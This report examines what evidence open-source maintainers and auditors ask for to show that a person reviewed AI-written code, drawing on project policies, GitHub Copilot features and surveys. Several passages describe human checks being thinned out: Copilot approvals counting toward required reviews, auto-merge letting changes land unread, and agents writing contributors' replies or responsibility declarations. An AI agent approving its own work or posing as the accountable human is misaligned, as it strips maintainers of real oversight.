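# Evidence of human oversight for AI-generated software contributions: what open-source projects and regulators ask for

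## What would count as evidence that a person approved an AI-written change?

Anyone may read, copy and change the source code of open-source software under a public licence. Outsiders contribute to much of it. A contributor, who usually cannot change the project's files directly, proposes a change, and a maintainer, who can, accepts or rejects it. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and on Android phones, is developed this way, as are many thousands of smaller libraries that companies build into commercial products.

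Many of these proposals now come from AI tools, particularly coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and can submit proposals with little or no step-by-step instruction. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), a survey of 281 projects' rules on AI, cites estimates that close to 30% of all projects and 76% of new projects on GitHub, the largest site for open-source code, had adopted coding agents by early 2026. People in the field distinguish AI-assisted work, which a person leads with help from a tool, from AI-generated work, which the tool mostly writes, but projects draw the line in different places. The maintainers of kornia, a computer-vision library, count autocompletion, refactoring and drafts as assistance, and anything an agent mostly produced as generation. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy and promise not to punish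 anyone over it.

Many projects ask contributors for some sign that a person has checked an AI-written change, because an agent can write one in minutes but checking it still takes a person's time. Auditors and regulators make a similar-sounding request of companies that ship software, mostly under rules that predate AI coding tools. But maintainers and auditors want to know different things, so evidence that satisfies one can be nearly useless to the other.

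### From idea to release

To contribute a small fix to a library on GitHub, a person makes a personal copy of the project (a fork), or a separate line of work inside it (a branch), and edits the files there. Each saved change is a commit, recorded with an author, a date and a message. The contributor then opens a pull request, a proposal that the project take in one or more commits. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request's page shows the discussion, the commits, the results of automated tests, and the changed lines, on which reviewers can comment. A maintainer examines the change and may ask for revisions, then records an approval and merges the commits into the main code.

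Review is a person's examination of a change, and approval is the recorded decision to accept it. A person can approve a change without reviewing it carefully.

The project later publishes a release, and a company includes it in a product. The company has its own procedure for requesting, testing, approving and recording changes to its systems, which auditors call change control.

The kernel's developers instead email patches to mailing lists, often with a cover letter. Much of the record of who did what is in trailers, the labelled lines at the end of a commit message. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, circulated a patch with a "Signed-off-by" line from its author, Christian Brauner, three "Reviewed-by" lines from other developers, and a further sign-off from Jonathan Corbet, who was passing it along. A contributor who signs off certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a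 short statement that they have the right to submit the work under the project's licence.

AI tools can now take each of these steps. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* describes a procedure in which an assistant finds a bug, tries to reproduce it, writes a fix, builds and tests the fix, commits it with a detailed message and works out which maintainers should receive it. But the kernel's developers do not let the assistant send anything itself. GitHub's agent, Copilot, opens the pull request itself and requests a review. Since March 2026, when GitHub published *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026), users can also tell Copilot to fix failing tests or address a reviewer's comment, and it then pushes the new code.

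Safeguards are being automated too. By default, a person must press a button before a project's automated workflows, including tests, run on Copilot's code, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub has given administrators a setting to skip that step, with a warning about the risk (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). In August 2026, it extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot itself (GitHub, 2026). The Linux kernel also has a review bot, Sashiko. Kernel developers run several models over each patch, hoping to weed out invented findings (Posch, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, 2026).

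GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a feature in September that lets Copilot's approval count toward the number a project requires. The feature is off by default. Administrators who turn it on can limit it to certain files, and any new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. GitHub's *Pull requests documentation* also describes an auto-merge option, which merges a pull request once it meets every requirement. If a project requires one approval and uses both features, a change can be merged into its main code without a second person having opened it.

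### Five claims inside one phrase

"A person approved this" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own kind of support.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| AI was used | A statement by the contributor, in the pull request or in a trailer such as "Assisted-by" |
| A person read the change | A statement, or edits and comments that somebody who had not read it would be unlikely to make |
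| That person understood and tested it | Test results that others can reproduce, and a conversation in which the person explains the change |
| A person with authority accepted it | A system record of which account approved the change, and when |
| A named person answers for it | A signature, such as a sign-off |

Any of these can also be given as an attestation, which is a signed statement by a person or system that a specific step took place.

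Disclosing that AI was used doesn't show whether anybody checked the result. Projects' forms can combine disclosure with a claim of review. Contributors to picoclaw, an AI project whose policy Hora and colleagues reproduce, must pick one of three levels of AI involvement, and the highest covers code that AI wrote and the contributor "reviewed and validated". A contributor who has not read the AI-written code therefore has no accurate box to tick. The maintainers of Requests, a widely used Python library, separate responsibility from disclosure by telling contributors to delete any trailer that names an AI tool as co-author and to "take full ownership of every line".

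Reading a change leaves no direct trace, but timestamps can suggest that nobody read it closely. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes one account that opened 12 pull requests in under three hours at Apache DataFusion, a database query engine that Andrew Lamb helps maintain, and other accounts that had submitted more than 500. Lamb thinks it unlikely that any person paid significant attention to that many. A slow pace is weaker evidence that someone did read the changes, since a contributor who sends one pull request a week may not have read it either.

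Test results are better evidence, but they show only that the code does what the tests check, not that a person understands it, and an agent may have written the tests. Much of the AI-generated code that Lamb sees is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or patches a symptom without fixing the cause. A conversation with the author might reveal this where a passing test would not. On one DataFusion pull request, Lamb asked the author to read a long set of generated comments and rewrite them in their own words, and after a few rounds the change had shrunk from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. But an agent can also write the author's replies, which is presumably part of why the maintainers of DuckDB, a database, reserve the right to hide comments they believe AI wrote.

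Acceptance has the best records of the five, because the hosting site automatically logs the account and time of every approval. The log doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the change. Lamb reports that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests, apparently based only on a coding agent's approval. In such a case, the log accurately records that a person with authority accepted the change, but it may be that no person has read it.

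The kernel's developers forbid AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line because, they say, only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). They also make the human submitter responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code and for the contribution as a whole. The line doesn't show whether the submitter reviewed the code, but it does identify a person to go back to when something breaks, which is useful even if that person was careless.

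### The contributor's check and the maintainer's approval

Before submitting a change, the contributor is supposed to read, understand and test it. The maintainer then decides whether to accept it. Open-source projects mostly ask for evidence of the contributor's check, while company auditors mostly ask for evidence of the approval.

Maintainers know whether they have reviewed a change themselves, but they cannot see what the contributor did before submitting it. The hard work of writing a pull request used to serve as a rough substitute for that knowledge, and Lamb took it as evidence of commitment to the project. Once a short prompt could produce the same pull request, maintainers could no longer tell how much effort went into it, which is partly why they began to ask for explicit assurances.

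Under the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should understand their entire submission and be ready to defend it. They should state which tools they used, on which parts, and how they tested the result. If a few short prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. Anyone who cannot defend a change should not submit it, and if they do, maintainers may reject it without detailed review. The guidelines justify these expectations by the scarcity of reviewers' time. A contributor's check can save that time only if it happens before the maintainer's review.

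The people who change a company's code are mostly employees, so the company knows who they are and has authority over them. Its auditor worries instead that one of them, through fraud or haste, will change an important system, such as the one that calculates the accounts, without anyone else agreeing to it. The usual remedy is two-person review, a rule that two different trusted people, often the author and a reviewer, must agree to a change. The auditor, who may arrive months later, can pick a sample of changes and check whether each has an approval from someone other than its author, dated before the release. The auditor can confirm this from a log, but not from a programmer's sincere assurance of having understood the code.

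When an employee asks a coding agent for a change and then approves it, the record shows two accounts, but only one person was involved. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count, and someone else must approve it. GitHub's generated release notes have also named the person who asked for a change beside the agent that opened the pull request since June 2026, when GitHub posted *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026). But where administrators let Copilot's own approvals count, a pull request written by one employee can get its required approval from Copilot, without a second person being involved.

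The split between projects and auditors has exceptions. Hora and colleagues found projects revising their policies to cover AI-generated reviews, and those rules concern approval. A company that ships open-source code also depends on both kinds of evidence. Its own change record may cover only the decision to upgrade a library to a new release, while that release contains hundreds of changes by people the company doesn't know. Only the project's records or its maintainers could help establish whether anybody read those changes.

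### A short timeline

For more than twenty years, auditors have asked for evidence that a person approved a software change, but nearly all such demands from open-source projects date from the last two or three years.

- 2002: The US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which made listed companies answer for their internal controls over financial reporting. Much of auditors' interest in change records goes back to it.
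- 14 April 2024: The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned contributions created with the help of AI language tools, one of the first such bans. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) gives copyright, quality and ethical reasons, among them the "unfair human effort" of reviewing such work, and leaves room to revisit the ban.
- December 2024: The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a security law for products with digital elements, entered into force.
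- January 2025: The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers change control at banks and other financial firms, began to apply.
- Late 2025: At the kernel's Maintainers Summit, Sasha Levin pressed for a written position on AI tools. As It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) recounts, the developers settled on human accountability, disclosure of tools, and no purely machine-generated submissions.
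- 2026: Written policies multiplied. Of 92 dedicated AI policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, projects created 8 in 2025 and 84 in 2026. The kernel's rules shipped with Linux 7.0 in April.
- 11 September 2026: The date that the Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted, set for manufacturers to start reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents.
- October 2026: The kernel's maintainers decided to drop the compulsory "Assisted-by" trailer. They still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but in the cover letter, according to the account that LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes from the news site LWN. The sign-off and the duty to review stayed.
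- 11 December 2027: The date that the Act, as adopted, set for most of its remaining duties.

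## Why do maintainers ask for it?

Maintainers have four main reasons for wanting evidence that a person checked an AI-written change. Reviewing a change can take longer than producing it. If the submitter doesn't understand the code, nobody can answer questions about it. The code's origin and licence may be uncertain. And some changes come from autonomous agents with no identifiable person behind them. The review workload is by far the best documented of these reasons, though it is much heavier for some projects than for others.

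### How much has the workload grown?

Coding agents often leave traces in a project, such as configuration files or a line naming the agent as co-author of a commit. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) uses a search for these traces in early April 2026 to estimate that agents were used in 26–33% of 127,670 older GitHub projects and 72–76% of 12,794 projects started since late August 2025. The lower figure in each range counts only projects with a visible trace, and the higher one adds an estimate of projects whose developers used agents but left none. Adoption had risen quickly. The same team's *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives 15–19% of projects for mid-October 2025, and *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and Degueule, 2026) later put the share at 22–29%.

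These traces may come from a project's own developers, so they don't measure how many AI-written changes outsiders send in. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, and their developers are presumably keener on agents than most developers are.

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, came closer to measuring the effect on maintainers. (AI slop is maintainers' term for low-quality AI output that people submit with little checking, and a DDoS is an attack that overwhelms a server with traffic.) They collected 1.2 million pull requests and 0.8 million issues, which are bug reports and requests, from 294 popular GitHub projects. Because they had no comparable group of projects unaffected by AI, they used a Bayesian structural time series, a statistical model that projects a measure forward from its past week-to-week variation, in this case during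 2023 and 2024. They estimated the effect as the gap between that projection and what happened in 2025.

| Contributors | Pull requests in 2025, compared with projection | Share merged, compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.8% more (about 520 a week) | 1.1% lower |
| Those who contributed more than once | 6.9% more (about 497 a week) | 3.5% lower |
| One-time contributors | 5.8% more (about 25 a week) | 18.2% lower |

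About 95% of the extra pull requests came from people who contributed more than once, so the increase did not come mostly from strangers, as is often assumed. But one-time contributors fared much worse than before. Based on the figures, projects would normally have merged about half of these contributors' pull requests, but merged about 40% in 2025.

The directions of these changes are more trustworthy than their sizes. The overall fall in the merge rate is smaller than the fall in either group, which is odd, since the mix of contributors barely changed. A few large projects may account for much of the growth. Kibana, a data-visualisation tool, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to about a third of the estimated excess across all 294 projects. The team couldn't see who had used AI, so something else that changed in 2025 may explain part of the result.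 As a test, they pretended that the change had come a year earlier. The model correctly showed no effect for pull requests but a spurious one for issues, so their findings on issues are weak.

Many maintainers may see little AI slop. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop, in only 76 of 10,000 popular projects.

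### Review costs more than generation

Where slop does arrive, one careless contributor can create a lot of work. The figures below are invented for illustration. They are for one person who spends an eight-hour day producing changes for a project.

| Method | Contributor's time per change | Reviewer's time per change | Changes in a day | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 2 | 1 hour |
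| Using an agent, without checking | 5 minutes | 40 minutes | 96 | 64 hours |
| Using an agent, then reading and testing | 50 minutes | 20 minutes | 9 | 3 hours |

In this example, an unchecked change takes longest to review because the reviewer is the first person to read it. When the contributor reads and tests each change first, total review time falls from 64 hours to three. Most of that reduction comes from having fewer changes to review, and some from quicker reviews. Requiring contributors to check their changes therefore limits how much one person can submit, even if the checking is mediocre.

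AI can help reviewers too, but it may not help enough. If better tools cut the reviewer's time to 10 minutes per change, the 96 unchecked changes would still need 16 hours. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) argues more generally that as long as a person must check any part of each contribution, total review time grows with the number of contributions, while generating them still takes little effort.

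They call this a tragedy of the commons. In the ecologist Garrett Hardin's example, each herder gains by adding cattle to a shared pasture but suffers only a small part of the harm from overgrazing, so the herders ruin it. In software, the shared resource is reviewers' time. A contributor gains a quick fix or a busier-looking profile, while someone else has to check the work.

The analogy isn't perfect, because maintainers can refuse to review a change, whereas Hardin's herders couldn't keep others off the pasture. Baltes and colleagues account for this by drawing on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that preserved shared resources by setting and enforcing their own rules. For software, they suggest a rule that contributors supply evidence of checking before a reviewer looks at a change. They would apply it to every contribution, because nobody can verify that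 people have disclosed all their AI use.

Some of the evidence comes from developers' complaints. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News. One developer reported that their team had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day, and another reported feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code" when reviewing. The study searched for discussions containing "AI slop", which favours people who were already annoyed, and some of the posts are about workplaces rather than open source. The posts help explain how the burden arises, but they can't show how common it is.

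Because generating code with AI takes so little work, the apparent effort behind a pull request also no longer signals commitment, as Lamb noticed at DataFusion. Someone who only wanted to pad a profile used to have little reason to spend four hours on a change, but can now send a similar-looking pull request after five minutes. Effort was never a perfect signal, since people can work hard on a bad idea, but maintainers got it without asking.

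Afroz and colleagues read the mailing list of a programme in which experienced developers mentor new ones. One mentor wrote that a patch used to show what had confused its author, and that language models now hide this. Another felt that mentors were doing "free work for robots". For these mentors, reviewing a weak first attempt had been a way to train a future colleague, and it is much less worthwhile if nobody learns from the review.

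### Better reports, more work: curl

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs in billions of devices, have dealt with both good and bad AI contributions. Since 2019, they had run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. Afroz and colleagues recount that during 2025 the maintainers received so many plausible but false AI-generated reports that the valid share fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, announced that the programme would stop at the end of January. He hoped that this would reduce what he called "terror reporting".

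The project also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) called this a mistake in *curl security moves again* and moved the reports back to HackerOne starting 1 March, still without rewards.

Then the reports got much better. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the project was receiving about twice as many as in 2025, and almost all showed signs of AI use. Of these reports, 15–16% identified real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the slop. Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), said that the project had changed nothing and "the tooling changed". In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him that they saw the same trend, which supports his explanation, though ending the payments may have deterred some of the worst reporters.

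Accurate reports were exhausting too. In a May post quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026), Stenberg described receiving more than one report a day, and his wife had begun to worry about his working hours. Many of the reports mattered. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced an October release that would fix 22 flaws, one of them severe. But by then the team had needed a rest and had refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

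In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for security flaws in open-source projects, reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities in curl. The curl team had asked to join the service. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counted five real vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three things that weren't bugs, and one report that was wrong and whose suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned of. Although 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, the maintainers still had to work through reports that were far too long, decide how serious each problem was, and usually write the fix.

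If reporters had checked their findings in 2025, curl's maintainers would have avoided most of the false reports. Checking would save them much less work on accurate reports, because someone on the team must still assess and fix each problem. Stenberg still wants the human to contribute, but only a short opening paragraph that explains the problem before the AI's full report.

### A maintainer who welcomes AI

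Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal windows into other programs. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI, and he is grateful for them. Early AI-written fixes tended to patch a bug's symptom without fixing its cause, but over the past year they have improved to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark".

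Before that, users mostly sent him bug reports, and he fixed the bugs if he had a free evening. Now many send detailed pull requests. He sees each one as proof that a real person ran into a real problem, and he finds that more useful than his own wish list, even when the code needs more work.

AI contributions have improved at both SwiftTerm and curl, but only de Icaza seems to have gained time from this. SwiftTerm's contributors do work that he would otherwise have done himself. Stenberg's experience differs partly because AI tools tend to find problems in curl that no user has ever run into, so many reports describe problems his team might never have needed to fix.

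He can also review patches with less effort than most maintainers could. Before reading a patch closely, he runs AI review tools from Anthropic and OpenAI on it at his own expense, and they catch design flaws that would take him hours to trace. His 80% figure is an estimate for one library, and he concedes that this kind of review would be hard to scale up in projects whose few maintainers are already overworked.

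### Somebody has to answer questions

Reviewers sometimes need to know why a change works the way it does before they can decide whether to accept it. If the submitter doesn't know, the reviewer has to work it out alone. De Icaza describes contributors who paste his review comments into a chatbot and post whatever comes back, and he calls them "promptsplainers". They add nothing to the conversation, since he could have asked the chatbot himself. In one post that Baltes and colleagues analysed, a reviewer asked the submitters whether they knew what their code did, and turned it down when they didn't.

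A contributor's ability to explain their code can matter even though AI tools can often explain it well. The contributor can know things that the tool doesn't, such as how they ran into the problem and what they need the fix to do. They may also be willing to return if the fix breaks something else.

Maintainers seem to value evidence of human oversight. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures they would be likely to adopt in their own projects. Of these, 67% chose requiring contributors to show that they understand their submissions, and 63% chose mandatory disclosure of AI use.

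A very large change can be hard to accept even when its author understands it, as the maintainers of Node.js found in early 2026. Node.js is a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers. In January, Matteo Collina, a member of its technical steering committee, opened a pull request for a virtual file system, which lets programs treat data in memory as if it were files on a disk. The pull request had about 19,000 lines across 100 files, according to InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026).

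Collina disclosed that he had built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Platformatic's *Why Node.js needs a virtual file system*, he says he left the tedious parts to the agent, concentrated on the design, and reviewed every line. By his account, the work would normally have taken months and would never have happened without AI.

Reviewers found important problems even though Collina was well known, had disclosed his use of AI and said he had reviewed the whole contribution. Joyee Cheung, whom he calls the most thorough reviewer, pressed him on the security of the design and objected to giving users access to an internal function. She also pointed him to a requirements document that a Node.js working group had compiled over four years.

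In March, Fedor Indutny, a long-standing contributor, and others started a petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core* (2026), calling on the steering committee to vote against AI-assisted development. The petitioners argued that accepting such code would damage the trust that Node.js had earned through careful handwritten work. They also wanted reviewers to be able to reproduce generated code without paying for an AI subscription. According to Node Weekly (2026), commenters on Reddit mostly favoured AI but opposed pull requests of more than 10,000 lines in general. Node.js has since added the virtual file system as an experimental feature (Node.js, *Virtual File System*).

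Collina could presumably answer most questions about his own design, so a rule that contributors must understand their code wouldn't have settled the dispute. The reviewers would still have had 19,000 lines to review. A size limit would have addressed the Reddit commenters' complaint more directly, but it wouldn't have satisfied the petitioners, who objected to AI-written code in itself.

### Where the code came from

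Some of that objection concerns copyright. A language model can reproduce code from its training data, and the contributor may not know where the code came from or what licence covers it. The Node.js petition mentions a debate over whether people can honestly certify the Developer Certificate of Origin for AI-generated work. The OpenJS Foundation, to which Node.js belongs, has a legal opinion that they can.

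Careful review does little to resolve this worry, because a person could read and test every line without noticing that the code closely matches somebody else's file. For a maintainer who cares mainly about origin, a disclosure or a person who accepts responsibility is more useful than evidence that someone read the code.

But strict rules about where code comes from can discourage contributors from disclosing that they used AI. De Icaza recently offered a small bug fix to Godot, a large open-source game engine. He chose it as a trial from among the 60 to 80 improvements that his team keeps in its own copy of Godot, and the team had already tested it in production. He disclosed that he had used AI, and Godot's maintainers rejected the fix under their guidelines. De Icaza has an obvious stake in the matter, but the incentive he describes is real, because a contributor who doesn't disclose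 AI use has a better chance of getting the same patch accepted than one who does.

### Agents with nobody behind them

Many open-source contributors have always used pseudonyms, so maintainers often didn't know who was behind an account, but until recently they could safely assume it was a person. In early 2026, the maintainers of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, closed a pull request from an AI agent. De Icaza found a copy of SwiftTerm in which someone had apparently used an agent to fix all of the project's open issues in rapid succession. The fixes weren't worth merging, and that person never submitted them.

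Someone starts every agent, but the maintainer may have no way to find out who, which matters most when a change does harm. One Reddit commenter quoted by Afroz and colleagues suspected that people were building realistic GitHub profiles to attack software supply chains, that is, to gain a project's trust and then slip harmful code into it. A single comment is weak evidence that this is happening, but AI does make a convincing history of contributions much easier to produce.

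Nobody has a good count of how many contributions come from agents acting alone. Afroz and colleagues removed accounts whose names marked them as bots, so their figures leave out many declared agents. They also could not tell whether an agent was operating an account that looked like a person's.

In one survey, only 39% of practitioners were likely to base trust on verified identity or on an endorsement from existing members. The researchers attributed this to the extra work involved, so maintainers may still care who sends them code. Asking a named person to declare responsibility for the code, as the Linux kernel's developers do, takes much less work than checking identities. But whoever runs an AI agent can have it write that declaration too.

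## What do project policies require, and how common is each demand?

Most popular open-source projects have no written policy on AI contributions. Those that do usually allow AI-written code as long as a person checks it and takes responsibility for it. Bans are less common than readers might expect from the public arguments over AI, and maintainers' reasons for them vary considerably.

### Counting the policies

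Hora and colleagues began their survey of AI policies with the 2,000 active GitHub projects that had the most stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. They looked for rules on AI in dedicated policy files, general guides for contributors, and configuration files for coding agents. After discarding false matches, they had policies from 245 projects, or about 12%. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281.

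The true share of popular projects with a policy may be somewhat above 12%. The search would probably have missed rules that appear only on a project's website, and it covered agent configuration files only if they contained the word "policy".

The three researchers divided the policies among themselves and classified each on six points. Three points covered whether contributors may use AI in code, in communication, and in issues, including bug and security reports. The other three were whether contributors must disclose AI use, whether they are accountable for their submissions, and how closely a person must be involved. To test the method, two of the researchers separately classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 labels (90%). Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because many policies have no rule on several of the points.

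| Rule | Policies | Share of the 281 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code permitted | 214 | 76.2% |
| AI-written code encouraged | 20 | 7.1% |
| AI-written code forbidden | 42 | 14.9% |
| High level of human involvement required | 189 | 67.3% |
| Disclosure of AI use required | 137 | 48.8% |
| Disclosure explicitly not required | 13 | 4.6% |
| Contributor accountable for the submission | 122 | 43.4% |
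| AI forbidden in communication | 78 | 27.8% |
| AI permitted or encouraged in communication | 41 | 14.6% |
| AI forbidden for issues, bugs and security reports | 41 | 14.6% |
| AI permitted or encouraged for issues, bugs and security reports | 47 | 16.7% |

Of the policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code. These percentages are shares of projects that have a policy, not of all projects. Even if all 42 bans on AI code came from the 2,000 popular projects, they would cover only about 2% of those projects, and compulsory disclosure would cover at most 7%. Projects without an AI policy still have their ordinary rules, and their maintainers can ask a contributor about AI during a review.

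The researchers counted human involvement as high if contributors had to take steps such as reviewing, testing and explaining their work. A maintainer can tell contributors to understand their code without asking for evidence that they do.

Requests for evidence seem to be less common. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, sorted the rules of 67 prominent projects and communities, as of February 2026, by the maintainers' main reasoning. Maintainers wanted to keep AI contributions out in 14, accepted them under special conditions in 40, and relied mostly on the quality rules that apply to any contribution in 13. They asked for supporting material, such as test logs or steps to reproduce a bug, in half of the 40 and in four of the 13. At kornia, for example, contributors must paste part of their test log into any pull request that changes what the code does.

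Yang and colleagues warn that their numbers don't estimate how common each approach is. They found 37 of their cases among the 800 most-starred projects and the other 30 by following links from those projects' policies and discussions. The categories also overlap, since maintainers combined more than one line of reasoning in 23 cases. The two people classifying the projects disagreed most often over whether a set of rules was specific to AI or just restated ordinary standards.

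The choice of projects can greatly change the results. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), a survey by a software-industry analyst firm, began with 32 organisations and grew to 86, largely because readers suggested more. By April, RedMonk had found formal policies at 72 of them, a far higher share than Hora and colleagues' 12%, because it had looked for organisations with policies. The survey is more useful for showing why organisations adopt policies than how common policies are. RedMonk rated concern about code quality and reviewers' time above concern about copyright in most policies, but acknowledges that other researchers might rate them differently.

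### Has opposition softened?

An earlier study, Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, covered 118 policies from 1,000 popular projects.

| Finding | 118 policies | 281 policies |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributions allowed | 78% | 83.3% |
| AI contributions opposed | 22% ("discouraged") | 14.9% ("forbidden") |
| Disclosure required | 51% | 48.8% |
| Human involvement required | 74% | 67.3% ("high") |

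The first row is weak support for Hora and colleagues' conclusion that projects don't seem to be moving toward restriction, though they may be right. The second sample includes less popular projects, an extra type of file and 36 hand-picked policies. The researchers also changed their categories. In the first study, the 26 policies that "discouraged" AI included that of Mastodon, a social network, whose maintainers wrote that they "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions. That wording is milder than a ban, so the new definition alone could explain the apparent fall in opposition.

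Counting each policy separately also overstates how independent the policies are. Ghostty, a terminal program, and RustPython, a version of the Python language, have almost the same two sentences on disclosure in their policies. The policies of Mastodon and CloudNativePG, which runs databases on clusters of servers, both describe the human contributor as "the sole party responsible for the contribution". A demand may therefore be common partly because maintainers copied a text that included it.

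### Why some projects forbid AI

The programming language Zig has one of the strictest bans on AI use. Under its *Code of Conduct*, contributors may not submit AI-generated code or prose, even if they paraphrase it. They also may not use AI to find bugs, fix spelling, translate, or brainstorm ideas that they then share. In the project's own forums, they may not discuss using chatbots.

Loris Cro, who works for the Zig Software Foundation, explains the reasoning in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026), comparing helping a newcomer to placing a bet. A maintainer could often write the change faster alone, so helping is worthwhile only if the newcomer becomes a trusted and productive contributor. Zig's maintainers therefore care more about the person than about the first pull request.

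Cro says most AI contributions to Zig were bad bets. Some wouldn't compile, and some first-time contributors sent 10,000 lines at once. Other changes looked fine until the contributors answered questions with a chatbot's mistakes. Some of these contributors had denied using AI. Cro accepts that someone who uses AI could be a good contributor. But Zig gets more pull requests than its core team can handle, and he thinks it irrational to bet on AI users when so many other people want to contribute.

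Critics object that nobody can tell for certain whether AI wrote a change. Cro replies that this misses the point of the policy. His reply is fairly convincing, because contributors who rely on AI without understanding the code will probably reveal it eventually in discussion. Someone who secretly uses AI and does understand the code might never be caught, but by Cro's reasoning would do the project little harm.

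A ban can also keep out useful work, although the best-known example is doubtful. Bun, a system for running JavaScript, is written in Zig and owned by Anthropic, and its developers rely heavily on AI. Willison (2026) reports that they made Bun compile four times faster by changing their own copy of Zig, and that they don't plan to offer the change to Zig because of the ban. But one of Zig's core contributors said the maintainers would have refused the change anyway because it affects the language itself. The rule against using AI to find bugs may do Zig more harm, given how many real vulnerabilities people have found in curl with AI's help.

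Other maintainers forbid AI for legal reasons. According to Yang and colleagues, in February 2026 the maintainers of QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, were declining any contribution they believed included or derived from AI output, because the copyright and licence status of that output was unsettled. The developers of NetBSD, an operating system, presumed AI-generated code to be "tainted" and required written approval from their core team before anyone could commit it. Copyright was also one reason for Gentoo's ban.

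A court ruling or law that settled the copyright question in favour of AI users would remove the main reason QEMU's maintainers give for their ban, but not the main reason Zig's maintainers give for theirs.

Only 15 of Hora and colleagues' 281 policies ban AI in every kind of contribution. RedMonk found that many projects with strict rules for code make exceptions for documentation and translations. It also found that bans first appeared mostly in low-level system software, such as Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU, and later spread to desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP. In the autumn of 2026, nyalldawson (2026) proposed in *Add QEP428* to change the AI policy of QGIS, a mapping program, to a strict "NOT ALLOWED".

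### Permission with conditions

Blender's developers, who make 3D graphics software, want to train newcomers, as Zig's do, but have proposed a milder rule. Their *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* explains that educating a new developer can be worthwhile even when the reviewer could have made the change faster. They want reviewers to know whether they are working with a human, so that each reviewer can decide whether to make the effort. Zig's maintainers have in effect made that decision for all their reviewers. Blender's approach gives capable AI users a chance, but it relies on contributors to be honest about using AI, and the developers complain in the proposal that many are not.

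CloudNativePG's maintainers are more concerned with who must check the work. According to Yang and colleagues, they did not want a complete ban but expected contributors to prove that their work was sound. Contributors must take full responsibility for AI-assisted work and may never answer a reviewer's question with "The AI generated it". Ghostty's maintainers make a similar demand that they could test in conversation. Contributors must be able to explain what their changes do, and how they affect the rest of the program, without help from AI.

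Maintainers usually combine several conditions. The most common combination in Hora and colleagues' sample, found in 35 policies, covers code, human involvement, disclosure and accountability. Another 29 policies only have a rule about code, so contributors to those projects may know that AI is allowed but not what checks the maintainers expect.

### Indifference and encouragement

Some maintainers try to ignore how a contributor made the code. The maintainers of ClickHouse, a database, tell contributors that they needn't disclose AI use because AI is a normal tool, like a keyboard. Contributors to curl have the same licensing and quality duties whether or not they use AI. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a collection of add-ons for the command line, wrote that they were interested in accountability, not in policing tools.

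This approach makes sense if the problem is bad changes, whoever or whatever wrote them. It also avoids punishing people for being honest about AI. But few maintainers follow it completely. Oh My Zsh still asks contributors to mention AI if they used it "meaningfully". curl asks people who report security flaws to verify the problem and write the report themselves instead of pasting in an AI's version.

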